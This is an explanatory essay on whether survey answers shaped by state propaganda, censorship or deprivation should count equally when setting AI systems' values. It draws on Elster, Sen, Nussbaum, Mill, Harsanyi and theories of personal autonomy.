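# Whether views shaped by propaganda or deprivation should count in setting the values of AI systems

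## What it means for a view to count, and why its origin might matter

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide how those systems should behave, and some of them, along with academic groups, now ask the public. They run surveys and interviews, have people rank possible answers, or bring groups together to deliberate. This is called value elicitation. It is appealing because people all over the world use these systems, and a few engineers should not decide the systems' values alone. But asking everybody means asking people whose governments censor the news and decide what children learn about politics, and people who have lived with very few choices. Some of them would probably hold different views if they had grown up elsewhere. Philosophers and economists were debating whether that matters long before anyone surveyed the public about AI.

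Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree that "An AI assistant should decline to criticise the government of the user's country." A woman in a closed society, meaning a country whose government restricts information so heavily that most residents seldom encounter criticism of it, ticks "agree". She sincerely believes the statement and has given it about as much thought as most people give to survey items.

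If the designers of an AI system treat her answer like any other, it moves the system a little towards silence about governments, both hers and other people's. If they discount it, giving it less weight than other answers or none, they are telling her that her sincere opinion matters less than a Dane's. They could also try to work out what she would think if she knew more, or count her answer but rule out in advance any result that breaches human rights. The choice depends partly on how she came to agree and partly on what the designers are using her answer for.

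### Four routes to the same answer

A man who thinks an assistant should criticise any government that deserves it might still tick "agree" out of fear, because he does not trust the surveyor's promise of anonymity. This is preference falsification, which means saying something other than what one believes, usually because the truth is dangerous. It is a serious measurement problem for anyone running surveys in a closed society. The man has a view, but the surveyors have failed to collect it. The woman in the example is sincere, so her case is different.

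A person may also tick "agree" because she lacks facts. For example, if she has never heard that officials hid the death toll of a flood, she may suppose that criticism of the government is mostly foreign rumour. Her answer is sensible given what she knows, and the remedy, at least in principle, is to tell her the facts.

Suppose a man knows that people abroad criticise their governments, and he once wished he could do the same. He couldn't, and the wish was unpleasant. Over the years he has come to think that political criticism is vulgar and pointless, and that no decent assistant would take part in it. He has learned nothing new, but his preference has adjusted to the options he has. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference.

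Deliberate indoctrination is a different case. Officials wanted a girl to believe that criticising the government injures the nation, so they put that message in her lessons, textbooks and television programmes. As an adult she may know many facts, but the state has shaped how she interprets them and what strikes her as loyal or shameful.

A "propaganda-shaped view" is any sincere view that owes much to a government's control of information or teaching. This includes the view of the indoctrinated woman, and also that of the uninformed one if the government hid the flood. Several of these conditions often apply to the same person. For example, a man who gives the safe answer for twenty years may end up believing it. Distinguishing the conditions is still useful because they call for different responses. The frightened need better anonymity, the uninformed need information, and the man who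 has adapted needs wider options. The right response to indoctrination is much less clear.

### Elster's fox

In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used his theory of adaptive preferences to argue against utilitarianism, which he took to be the view that the justice of an arrangement is measured by how well it satisfies people's wants. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. On the utilitarian view, nobody loses anything if the fox goes without the grapes, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them, so his preference can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it.

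Elster spends much of the essay distinguishing this process from others that look like it, such as learning. He imagines a farm labourer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city for work, and comes to prefer the city. The labourer may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster's rough test is to send him back. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something; if his old preference returns, his wants were following his surroundings. The test is not conclusive, because addictions are also hard to reverse. Elster thinks the preferences of someone who has tried both lives deserve more weight than those of someone who has tried only one.

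The same test applies to the survey item. Suppose a resident of the closed society moves abroad, comes to disagree with the item, and then goes home. If she drifts back to agreeing, we learn little from either answer. If she still disagrees, it seems she learned something abroad.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from deliberate character planning, in which people train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Adaptation, he writes, goes on "behind my back", driven by the discomfort of frustrated desire. The planner tends to raise his opinion of what he can get, while the fox lowers his opinion of what he can't, often so far that he asks for even less than he could get.

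For propaganda, the most important distinction is between adaptation and manipulation by other people. Elster holds that adaptation arises within the person. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he does not think this benefit explains the contentment. The subjects are content because they found frustration unbearable. Similarly, nobody taught the fox in the fable to give up the grapes, and nobody gained when he did. Propaganda is therefore not a straightforward case of adaptive preference, and an argument about the fox does not automatically apply to someone who learned her politics from a state textbook.

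Elster condemns manipulated wants for violating autonomy, but only in a sentence. He may have thought the matter minor because he doubted that rulers can deliberately produce beliefs that suit them. Following Paul Veyne, a historian of authority in classical antiquity, he held that such beliefs arise only as a by-product of how rulers behave. That is an empirical claim, and ancient history is weak evidence for it in states that run every school and broadcaster. If Elster was right, much of what people call indoctrination is really adaptation; otherwise, indoctrination is a large problem that his theory mostly does not address.

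### Why a tally of wants may not settle the matter

One might reply that wants always come from somewhere, and that a fair procedure should just add up the ones people have. Elster's answer is an example about the Industrial Revolution. Call pre-industrial society *x*, industrial society *y*, and a further state in which industry's benefits are larger or reach more people *z*. Suppose that wants change along with the society:

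- In *x*, people's preferences favour *x* over both alternatives.
- In *y*, their preferences favour *z* over *y*, and *y* over *x*.
- Industry has raised hopes faster than incomes, so total satisfaction in *y* is lower than it used to be in *x*.

A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say whether industrialisation was a good thing, because the people in each society prefer their own. One who can add up satisfaction must conclude that people should have stayed in the pre-industrial society. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks wanting autonomously must sometimes matter more than getting what one wants, and he concludes that to judge preferences we sometimes need to know their history as well as their content.

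The survey item can have the same structure. Suppose most residents agree with it while their country is closed, but most would disagree some years after it opened. In each case, the majority favours the arrangement that shaped its views. Surveying more people in either period would not help decide which result an AI developer should use.

The example shows only that a want's history can matter. Elster admits he has no general criterion for an autonomous want, and without one it is hard to know which histories should worry us.

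### Sen's widows and Nussbaum's villagers

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argued that people in lasting deprivation limit their desires to what seems feasible and learn to "take pleasure in small mercies". This is sensible because it spares them disappointment, but it also means that measures of happiness or satisfied desire understate how badly off they are. Sen added that deprived people often come to accept an unequal order as legitimate, and that their acceptance helps it last.

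His best-known illustration is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) places the institute's 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Among the widows, 2.5 per cent said "ill" and none said "indifferent", according to the summary of Sen's figures in Karavolas's *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (2017). Yet widows were among the worst-off people in that society and often went without proper food.

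The contrast is striking, but its cause is less clear. Karavolas objects that the widows were wrong about how healthy they were, and did not prefer illness to health. That would make it a case of missing facts, or of what Elster calls misperceiving the situation, which he separates from adaptation. The figures would also have been the same if the widows had been unwilling to complain to a stranger. So the figures fit at least three of the four conditions above.

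Later evidence does not settle the question. *Morbidity in India since 1944* reports a search of the Indian literature that found only one published test of Sen's view, by Subramanian and colleagues in 2009. In national survey data from 2004, Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, found 13 per cent *more* illness among older widows than among older widowers. This is at most a hint that widows had become readier to recognise illness, because the 1944 and 2004 surveys covered different populations.

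The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives more detailed cases in *Women and Human Development*. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of women's lot. She later came to see it as a violation of her rights, and she now helps other women report beatings to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where the women did heavier work than the men for less pay and could not be promoted. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who lacked reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back.

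This last case is awkward for anyone who wants to judge views by their origin alone. A government set out to change what these women thought, and succeeded. Nussbaum knows that critics will call such programmes brainwashing. Explaining why this one was not requires a reason beyond the fact that the state did the teaching. The reason might be that what the state taught was true, that the women endorsed the change afterwards, or that clean water is good for people. Nussbaum relies chiefly on the last kind of reason, through her list of things every human life needs.

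It is still unclear how common adaptation is. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study of British people born in 1970. Burchardt found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who had the chance to stay in full-time education did so. Robeyns also cites David Clark's judgement that the overall evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support, and she warns researchers against seeing adaptation where there is none.

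### From one's own life to rules for everybody

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought the argument into AI ethics in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He considers six candidates for what an AI system should align with, from literal instructions to moral values. One is revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's behaviour. He gives three objections. First, people prefer things that harm them. Second, they have preferences about how others should live, and a system that automatically counts these can restrict other people's freedom. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances, and he quotes Sen on how a life of misfortune reconciles a person to deprivation. A system that learned from such preferences would rely on compromised data and could perpetuate past discrimination.

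Gabriel ultimately favours alignment with values, and he accepts that in practice this means people's *beliefs* about value. Our survey item collects beliefs of this sort. He does not return to adaptation when he discusses this option, although a person's past can shape these beliefs too.

The worry about adaptation needs some changes before it applies to beliefs like these. The standard cases concern a person's own life: the fox's grapes, the widow's health, Jayamma's wages. If we take those preferences at face value, the person who loses is the one who holds them. Nussbaum asks when preferences can support constitutional principles, which is closer to our question, but the preferences she examines are mostly about how the women themselves should live. The survey item proposes a rule that would govern everybody's assistant. If the woman who agrees with it gets her way, she may lose nothing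 she would ever miss, but her neighbour who wants to know about the flood does lose something.

Concern for the woman's own good, which motivates Sen's argument, gives a weaker reason for correcting her answer here than it would if she were describing her marriage. She also has less claim to decide the matter, though, because the rule binds other people. Gabriel's objection about preferences over other people's conduct therefore fits the item better than his objection about adaptation does. But it applies equally to a Dane with a free press who ticks the same box, so it gives no reason to treat the two differently.

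Robeyns comes closest to joining the two problems. She notes that when a group democratically chooses which parts of well-being matter, people raised to have low aspirations may leave things off the list because they believe them unattainable. The man who came to despise political criticism could in the same way leave it out of what an AI system's rules protect, and he would be deciding for people who have not given up on it.

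### Three ways for a view to count

So far "count" has covered several things, and the origin of a view bears differently on each.

A view can count as evidence of what is good for the person who holds it, and in that case its origin matters a great deal. If someone would have reported good health however ill she was, her report is weak evidence of her health. Sen argues in this context that a person's perceptions are not a definitive guide to her interests. But he also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of goals beyond her own welfare. He allows that her sense of obligation and legitimacy may matter in its own right, even though politics and education can change it. The woman's answer to the survey item looks more like an exercise of agency than a report on her welfare.

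A view can also count by being heard, which means that others listen to the reasons for it and answer them. Its history then hardly matters at first. The woman might say that an assistant built abroad has no business meddling in her country's politics, and that deserves a reply, whoever taught it to her. Elster discusses a similar theory of politics, from Jürgen Habermas, in which public discussion should transform preferences before anyone adds them up. Elster objects that a group can also reach agreement through conformity, so it still matters how the agreement came about. Hearing views this way is also difficult in practice when people only tick a box, because that doesn't record their reasons.

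Finally, a view can count as a vote, in which case everyone's has the same weight, whatever its origin. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) describes the formal theory of voting as taking preferences as given and assuming that the available options did not cause them. That assumption is likely to fail in a closed society. But it fails to some degree in most places, and democracies do not respond by inspecting voters' upbringings. Citizens are usually thought to have a vote because they are members of the public and have to live under the result, and to keep it even if their reasons are poor.

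A person can therefore consistently think that the woman's agreement is weak evidence about her own good, that the designers owe her a hearing, and that her tick should still weigh exactly as much as the Dane's. A person can also consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third. The dispute is sharpest over the vote, because a developer who wants to turn ten thousand ticks into one rule has to give each of them some weight.

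## Counting every sincere view equally

The simplest weight to give each tick is one. Under this approach, the designers discard answers that they have good reason to think insincere, such as the frightened man's, and count the rest equally, without asking how the woman in the closed society came to agree with the item. Defenders of this approach can accept that her upbringing may have harmed her, but they hold that the people running a survey have no business giving her answer less weight because of it.

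Democracies already count votes equally, however voters came to their views. If a man grew up in a sect that bans television and outside newspapers, his vote still counts as much as a political scientist's. Many people find such sects alarming, but most of them would be more alarmed if an official could decide which upbringings disqualify a voter.

Texas once placed a similar restriction on soldiers. Its constitution let members of the armed services vote only in the county where they had lived when they enlisted, so a soldier who later settled in Texas could not vote there. The state defended the rule before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Carrington v. Rash* (1965), arguing that soldiers might swamp the towns near their bases and that a commander might influence how his men voted. It was partly worried about opinions formed under someone else's authority. The Court said that Texas could check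 whether soldiers really lived there, but could not turn away those who did. It held that "fencing out" people because of how they might vote was unconstitutional. The Court added in *Evans v. Cornman*, a later case about people living on federal land in Maryland, that a supposed lack of interest in a state's affairs is often just a different interest.

These cases concern a state and its own residents. A survey is also a poor substitute for an election, because voters hear rival campaigns and can change their minds before the next ballot. If equal votes are fair partly because everybody may try to persuade everybody else, then a closed society lacks part of what makes them fair. A defender of equal counting can answer that the woman's government denied her open debate, and that giving her view less weight would not restore it. That seems right as far as she is concerned, but it is a weaker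 answer to the neighbour who has to live with the rule she favours.

### What weighting by competence has meant

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for unequal votes, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly everybody to have a vote, because he thought exclusion was degrading and expected rulers to neglect those who had no say. But he didn't think everyone should have an equal say. If two people share a business and disagree about it, he argued, the wiser one's opinion is worth more, and a constitution that counts their opinions equally implies something false. He limited this argument to joint concerns, and held that a person may follow her own opinion, however foolish, on a matter that affects only herself. The rule in our survey item would apply to everybody's assistant, so it is a joint concern, where Mill favoured giving some opinions more weight.

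Mill saw that it is difficult to find out who is wiser. He thought this impossible for individuals but roughly possible for large groups. He preferred to use an examination, but until a good one existed he proposed to go by occupation. He reasoned that an employer "must labour with his head" and so is on average more intelligent than his labourers, and that a banker is likely to be more intelligent than a tradesman. People in the occupations he ranked higher, along with graduates and members of the professions, might have two or more votes. Even the poorest person could earn extra votes by passing an examination, and the favoured class must never be able to outvote everyone else. Mill rejected wealth as a criterion, yet he would have kept the second votes that some richer people already had in other constituencies until a better test of education arrived, so for a time some votes would still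 have depended on property.

Mill also wanted people to pass a basic test before they could vote. Applicants would copy a sentence of English and do a sum in front of the registrar. Where society had failed to provide schools, he thought exclusion was "a hardship that ought to be borne". He would have liked to test history and geography as well, but he feared that letting officials judge these subjects would lead to "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud".

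His worry proved justified in the American South. From the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, registrars in several southern states could choose which passage an applicant had to read or explain and decide whether the answer was good enough. They used this discretion to keep Black citizens from voting. Many of those citizens had attended segregated schools that the same states underfunded. Congress eventually banned literacy tests for voting nationwide, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1970.

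Unequal counting can be honest despite this history. An AI developer might give less weight to propaganda-shaped views solely to get a better answer. But it could not investigate ten thousand upbringings, so it would need a proxy. The obvious proxy is the respondent's country, which would discount dissidents' views along with everyone else's. Discounting would also penalize people for lacking schooling or a free press that their government had withheld. The southern tests involved the same kind of injustice, which Mill was willing to tolerate in his own test.

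### Whether adapting to one's options is a fault at all

The argument from political equality would apply even if the woman's view were defective, but some philosophers doubt that adaptation is a defect. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey criticises the common practice of giving preferences an important role in morality, political justice and accounts of what is good for a person, then revising the theory when some adaptive preferences do not seem to deserve that role. Dorsey takes no stand on whether the usual examples are bad, but he argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

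One can reach this conclusion from two premises:

- If adjusting to the available options is what spoils a preference, it should spoil every preference that comes about in that way.
- Many preferences that come about in that way are perfectly all right.

One example of the second premise is a student who fails to get into medical school, becomes a teacher, and ten years later would turn down a place if someone offered it. Few people would call her preference for teaching suspect. Jayamma, who accepted lower pay than the men at her brick kiln, had also adjusted to what she could get. If her acceptance troubles us and the teacher's does not, the reason must be something other than the adjustment itself, perhaps the injustice of the pay or Jayamma's belief that nothing could change.

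This leaves plenty of ordinary reasons to doubt a preference. It may rest on a falsehood or too little thought, harm the person who has it, or be cruel to someone else. The woman who agrees with the survey item because she has never heard about the flood is missing a fact, which is a reason to doubt her answer whether or not she has adapted to anything.

Adaptation might still be useful evidence. If a person would have come to like whatever she was given, we learn little about how good it is from her liking it. Someone who agrees with Dorsey can reply that the real fault is her insensitivity to the merits of the options, which people can have without adapting. A contrarian who wants whatever he can't have is just as insensitive. This reply seems to succeed, but adaptation can still be a warning sign. The argument also doesn't cover manipulation. A critic could accept all of it and still object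 to the view of the girl with the state textbook because somebody set out to mislead her.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. Preferences normally give people some reason to act, and most preferences respond to past choices and available options, so he presumes that adaptive ones are rational too. The person's own appraisal can defeat this presumption. If she would endorse the preference on reflection, it is rational for her to pursue it, even if she has never reflected on it. In Bruckner's view, a fox who has lost his taste for grapes has made no mistake, unlike one who wrongly believes that the grapes are sour.

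The man who gave up wishing he could criticise his government, and now finds such criticism vulgar, would pass Bruckner's test if he thought about how this happened and was still glad of it. It is unclear how much thought is enough, and Bruckner admits that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work. People can endorse inconsistent preferences after thinking about them, and he believes that requiring full information would ask too much. This gap matters most for indoctrination, because a woman whose schooling taught her which thoughts are shameful will use those same standards when she reflects, and so will probably approve of what she already thinks.

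The defence is also limited, because it could prove only that a person has reason to act on his own preference. The man may be rational to keep quiet about politics, but that gives his neighbour's assistant no reason to keep quiet.

### Harsanyi's principle and his exceptions

Anyone who wants to take people's preferences as they come can readily cite the economist John Harsanyi. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he defends a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". An outsider may say that a person wants something bad for him, but only in the sense that it conflicts with what he wants at some deeper level.

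That qualification is large. Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in what people do, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Only true preferences enter his measure of social utility, the total he thinks morality should maximise. Later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi says the man's informed preference is for A.

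The same paper sets aside "spurious" preferences. Some come from compulsion, such as a neurotic person's urge to wash his hands all day. Others come from self-deception, as when people pretend to like something because it is fashionable and eventually convince themselves that they do. The same might be true of a man who gives the politically safe answer for twenty years until he believes it, though Harsanyi does not discuss such a case.

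Harsanyi's last exception is for preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, which he excludes even when they are someone's true preferences. He thinks our duty to help others satisfy their wants rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He says the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

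Harsanyi would therefore count what the woman would think if she knew about the flood, rather than what she actually thinks, and he concedes that nobody can observe this directly. His principle is also about what is good for *her*, so it supports taking her word about her own life more than it supports giving her a vote on the values of everyone's assistant. Someone who wants to count her tick as it stands has to argue from political equality instead.

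### Whether equal counting keeps the deprived where they are

The most serious objection to equal counting is that if designers go by what people ask for, those whom deprivation has taught to ask for little will get little. In their introduction to the same volume, Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime "may not have the courage to desire freedom", or may lack the experience to desire it. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, the political theorist de Vita concludes from problems with theories like Harsanyi's that we need some standard for comparing how well people live that does not depend on their own attitudes.

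An AI system could reinforce the views used to set its values. Suppose most residents of the closed society agree with the survey item, so the developer builds an assistant that will not criticise their government. Their children grow up asking this assistant about politics. When the developer repeats the survey, even more people agree, and the developer takes this as confirmation that it built what the public wanted.

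Defenders of equal counting reply that a view can get its full weight and still lose. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 300 live in closed societies. If 80 per cent of those 300 and 25 per cent of the others agree with a statement, 415 people agree, and the statement fails under majority rule even though every answer counted equally. Designers can also require more than a bare majority before they restrict what an assistant may say, and this requirement applies to everyone's answers alike.

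Defenders can add that discounting the views of deprived people does little to help them. It does not give Jayamma better pay or the woman a free press, and it reduces their influence on every question, including those they understand better than the designers do, such as what an assistant gets wrong about their work or their language. Mill thought that having a vote educates people, because others then have to address arguments to them. If so, counting people's views might gradually undo some of the adaptation, although ticking a box once seems unlikely to do much.

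These replies are good as long as only a minority holds the worrying view. If 600 of the 1,000 respondents live in closed societies, 580 people agree and the item passes. A higher threshold would block it, but if a large enough majority held the view, counting everyone equally would still mean that it prevails.

### When an indoctrinated majority turns on a minority

Suppose schools have taught most respondents to a survey that members of a small religious group are agents of a foreign enemy. The survey asks whether an AI assistant should refuse to help this group organise meetings. Seventy per cent sincerely say yes, and the group's members say no.

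Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would rule out some of these answers and probably miss many others. People who think their neighbours are spies may feel no spite and only want to keep their children safe. Correcting the false belief might change their answers, but the designers would then be counting views the majority does not hold. They could instead ignore preferences about how other people should live, but that would remove almost every question about how AI systems should treat their users. Or they could protect certain rights from any majority, but then equal counting alone would no longer decide the matter.

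Political equality does set one limit of its own. If everyone's view counts because everyone has equal standing, a majority cannot use the count to stop the minority's answers from counting next time. But the proposal about meetings does not break this limit, because the minority's answers would still count fully in the survey. A developer who counts all sincere views equally, and accepts no other limit, would have to build the assistant that turns the minority away.

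## Discounting views because of how they were formed

Counting answers equally assumes that each one expresses one person's own view. A critic can reply that in a closed society, a government that controls what its citizens learn can persuade many of them of its opinion. A survey team that counts each citizen's answer separately may then be counting the government's opinion many times.

Suppose a developer surveys 10,000 people, drawn from every country in proportion to its population, and 1,500 of them live in one large closed society. With a free press, 40 per cent of those 1,500 would have agreed that an assistant should decline to criticise the government of the user's country. After years of state lessons and broadcasts, 80 per cent agree, so the government has changed 600 answers. A country of ten million people gets only twelve or thirteen respondents in the same survey, so the government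 has changed nearly fifty times as many answers as that whole country gives. These figures are invented, and only field studies can show how much real textbooks and broadcasts change opinion.

Elster's argument about the fox is similar. The preface to a later edition of his book *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Whatever we did would satisfy them, so we could not use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Similarly, a government that could teach its citizens any view about AI would have their support for whatever rule it liked.

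The critic can also complain that the 600 answers are poor evidence. Agreement among many people is some reason to think a conclusion is right if they reached it independently, but if they all heard it from one source, their agreement adds little to the source's own claim. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to check that the first was accurate. This complaint matters if the developer wants the survey to find the best rule, while the complaint about unequal influence matters if the survey is meant to share power fairly.

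Both complaints must be about a monopoly on influence, rather than influence itself. A popular novelist may change thousands of minds, but nobody says that she votes thousands of times. Unlike the novelist, the government also silences the people who would have answered it. If officials had won those 600 people over in open debate, the critic would have little to object to.

It also doesn't show whose answers to discount. In the example, 1,200 residents agree with the item, and half of them would have agreed anyway. To discount only the others, the developer needs a way to tell which views are really people's own. Philosophers writing about personal autonomy have proposed several tests for this.

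### What makes a view someone's own

Elster thought that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs. He had no general criterion for autonomy, so he treated it as a "mere residual", meaning whatever desires are left once we remove those that certain irrational processes have shaped. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why those processes are bad for it. Elster's standard for beliefs, that they rest on the available evidence, is clearer, but it is awkward in a closed society, where the government decides what evidence is available.

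Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin both base their accounts of autonomy on the fact that people have wants about their wants, as when a smoker craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't. On Frankfurt's view, roughly, a want is a person's own if she wants to have it and endorses it. Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values. Such theories are called procedural accounts because a want can pass their test whatever its content.

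Marilyn Friedman raised a well-known difficulty for theories that give authority to higher-order wants, which are wants about one's own wants. In her example, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. These theories must give authority to the second want, even though her reluctance to do the dishes looks more like her own. Colburn thinks the example troubles us because of where her higher-order want came from. Dworkin partly answered the difficulty by also requiring "procedural independence", which means that nobody has subverted the person's ability to reflect, for instance by hypnosis or manipulation. He admitted that he had no general account of which influences do this.

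John Christman made the origin of a want part of the test. As Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, he started from Frankfurt and Dworkin and added the process by which a person came to have her beliefs and desires. This makes his theory a historical account, on which a want is autonomous only if the person acquired it in an acceptable way. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman first proposed:

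- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance does not come from something that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later changed the first condition. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he asks whether the person would disavow the trait itself if she knew how she had come by it. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and whose devotion comes entirely from that experience. If she would repudiate her devotion on learning this, it is not autonomous. But if someone thinks her parents were too strict and is still content with how she turned out, her traits meet the condition.

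For Christman, a person's reaction on reflection does not count if drugs, intimidation or similar influences determined it in advance. These influences include schooling that severely limits the chance to ask questions and reach fairly independent conclusions. He also says that to decide competently a person needs, among other things, access to "minimally accurate information". Both requirements matter a good deal for closed societies.

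Alfred Mele developed his own historical account in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He imagines two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works tirelessly because, over many years, she has come to value hard work. Beth is more easy-going until her dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. Both women now endorse their values wholeheartedly, so both pass Frankfurt's test. Mele thinks that Beth's new values are not her own, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life. He applies this verdict to cases where the person cannot in practice shed the value and did not arrange the bypassing herself.

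Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself only if she would endorse the value on reflection and her thinking is independent. Covert influence destroys this independence, and he calls an influence covert if it can explain her commitment to the value only while she is unaware of that explanation.

Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream in the interval and assume they just like it. If the manager told them what he had done, some might lose the desire and others might find their own reasons to keep it, but the flashes alone would no longer explain it. Colburn claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, so a view free of such influence could still lack independence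 for some other reason.

### Four people who agree with the survey item

Imagine four residents of the closed society who sincerely agree with the item.

- **The pupil** is eighteen. From the age of six she learned from a state textbook that critics of the government help foreign enemies, and her teachers punished pupils who questioned this.
- **The viewer** is a middle-aged man who has seen only state television. He thinks carefully about what he watches, but he has never heard that officials hid the death toll of the flood.
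- **The loyalist** knows that state television leaves out bad news. She could watch foreign channels at her brother's flat, but she prefers the state's programmes because they make her feel proud and calm.
- **The reader** has followed the foreign press for years and knows the main arguments against the item. He still agrees with it, because he thinks that machines built abroad should stay out of his country's politics.

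The table shows the results of applying the philosophers' tests to these people, assuming each of them endorses the view on reflection. None of the philosophers discusses these cases.

| Test | Pupil | Viewer | Loyalist | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: no distorting process | Fails | Unclear | Depends on whether she chose or adapted | Passes |
| Frankfurt: higher-order endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
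| Dworkin: endorsement with independence | Probably fails | Unclear | Passes | Passes |
| Christman: no disavowal in light of history | Fails if her schooling was restrictive enough | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |
| Mele: no bypassing | Fails if she cannot shed the view | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Colburn: no covert influence | Depends on how the lessons worked | Fails | Passes | Passes |

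The pupil looks like the clearest case for discounting. But if she learned exactly how officials wrote her textbook and said she was grateful to them, her view would count on Frankfurt's test. Christman would disregard her gratitude if her schooling had left her too little room to question anything. Mele's test is harder to apply, because a six-year-old has only modest powers of reasoning to bypass. It matters more whether she can give up the view now if she meets a good argument against it.

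Surprisingly, Colburn's test hardly applies to the pupil, because a textbook is not secret. If someone asks her why she thinks critics are dangerous, she can answer, perhaps proudly, that she learned it at school. The influence would be covert if the lessons worked by, say, linking criticism with disgust in a way she could not recognise without weakening the effect. But open and relentless teaching, which is what most people mean by indoctrination, may not be covert at all.

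The result is reversed for the viewer. He believes that critics of the government make things up, partly because officials concealed the flood. If he knew that they had concealed it, he would know that it had happened, so his belief depends on an influence he has not noticed. This seems to be covert influence in Colburn's sense. The case is less clear if he knows that censors cut the news but not what they cut.

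Yet the viewer has drawn a sensible conclusion from the evidence he has, which is all that Elster asks of a belief. He also passes Mele's bypassing test, because nobody has bypassed his reasoning. But Mele separately requires that people's beliefs allow informed deliberation, and the viewer's do not. Christman's requirement of minimally accurate information leads to a similar result. Censorship has damaged the viewer's evidence, while the pupil's schooling may have damaged her ability to use evidence, and each test detects one kind of damage better than the other.

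Christman's test is also complicated to apply to the viewer because *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) leaves open whether his model covers beliefs as well as preferences. The paper uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, so an opinion about how assistants should behave probably falls within the model. But the problem in the viewer's case is a factual belief underlying that opinion.

The loyalist may count as autonomous if she chose to let state television shape her views. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to form her choices, and that in her case the process expresses self-government. Colburn allows something similar when he mentions a person who fails to change her own character and knowingly hands herself over to an expert in covert persuasion. But if the loyalist's schooling gave her the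 taste for state television, we still have to ask whether she formed that taste autonomously. Elster would also want to know whether she chose the programmes or just stopped wanting others during years when she couldn't get them.

Even so, the government gains one answer from the loyalist, just as it does from the viewer. A defender of discounting who cares only about how many answers the government gains would have to discount her too. The better reply is that the government does not control everything she hears. She can watch foreign channels at her brother's flat, and if she stays at home, the government has won her over much as a broadcaster in an open society might. That reply fails if she could lose her job for watching those channels.

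The reader passes every test. Even if he first got the view from a textbook, he resembles the cinema-goer who learned about the flashing advertisements and found his own reasons to want ice cream. One might still suspect that he would have found an argument for the view no matter what he read. A survey answer can't rule that out, and the same suspicion applies to educated people everywhere.

### Whether propaganda bypasses reason

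If propaganda bypasses people's reasoning, then tests like Mele's and Dworkin's should catch most of its results. Jason Stanley has long held roughly that view of propaganda. In *Propaganda*, Quaranto and Stanley assume that propaganda bypasses reason and ask why it so often looks reasonable. Their main example is Frederick Hoffmann's *Race Traits of the American Negro* (1896), a book full of statistics that claimed to show that Black people were naturally prone to early death and crime. Hoffmann blamed similar problems among white European immigrants on their surroundings, but he dismissed environmental explanations for Black people because he had accepted a stereotype before he looked at the evidence.

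Quaranto and Stanley similarly describe censorship as silently removing some answers from consideration, while what remains looks like a full and informative account. They add that when propagandists hide the source of their propaganda, people may take the resulting belief for their own. Both points fit the pupil. Her textbook may contain accurate dates and figures, but she reads them assuming that critics are traitors.

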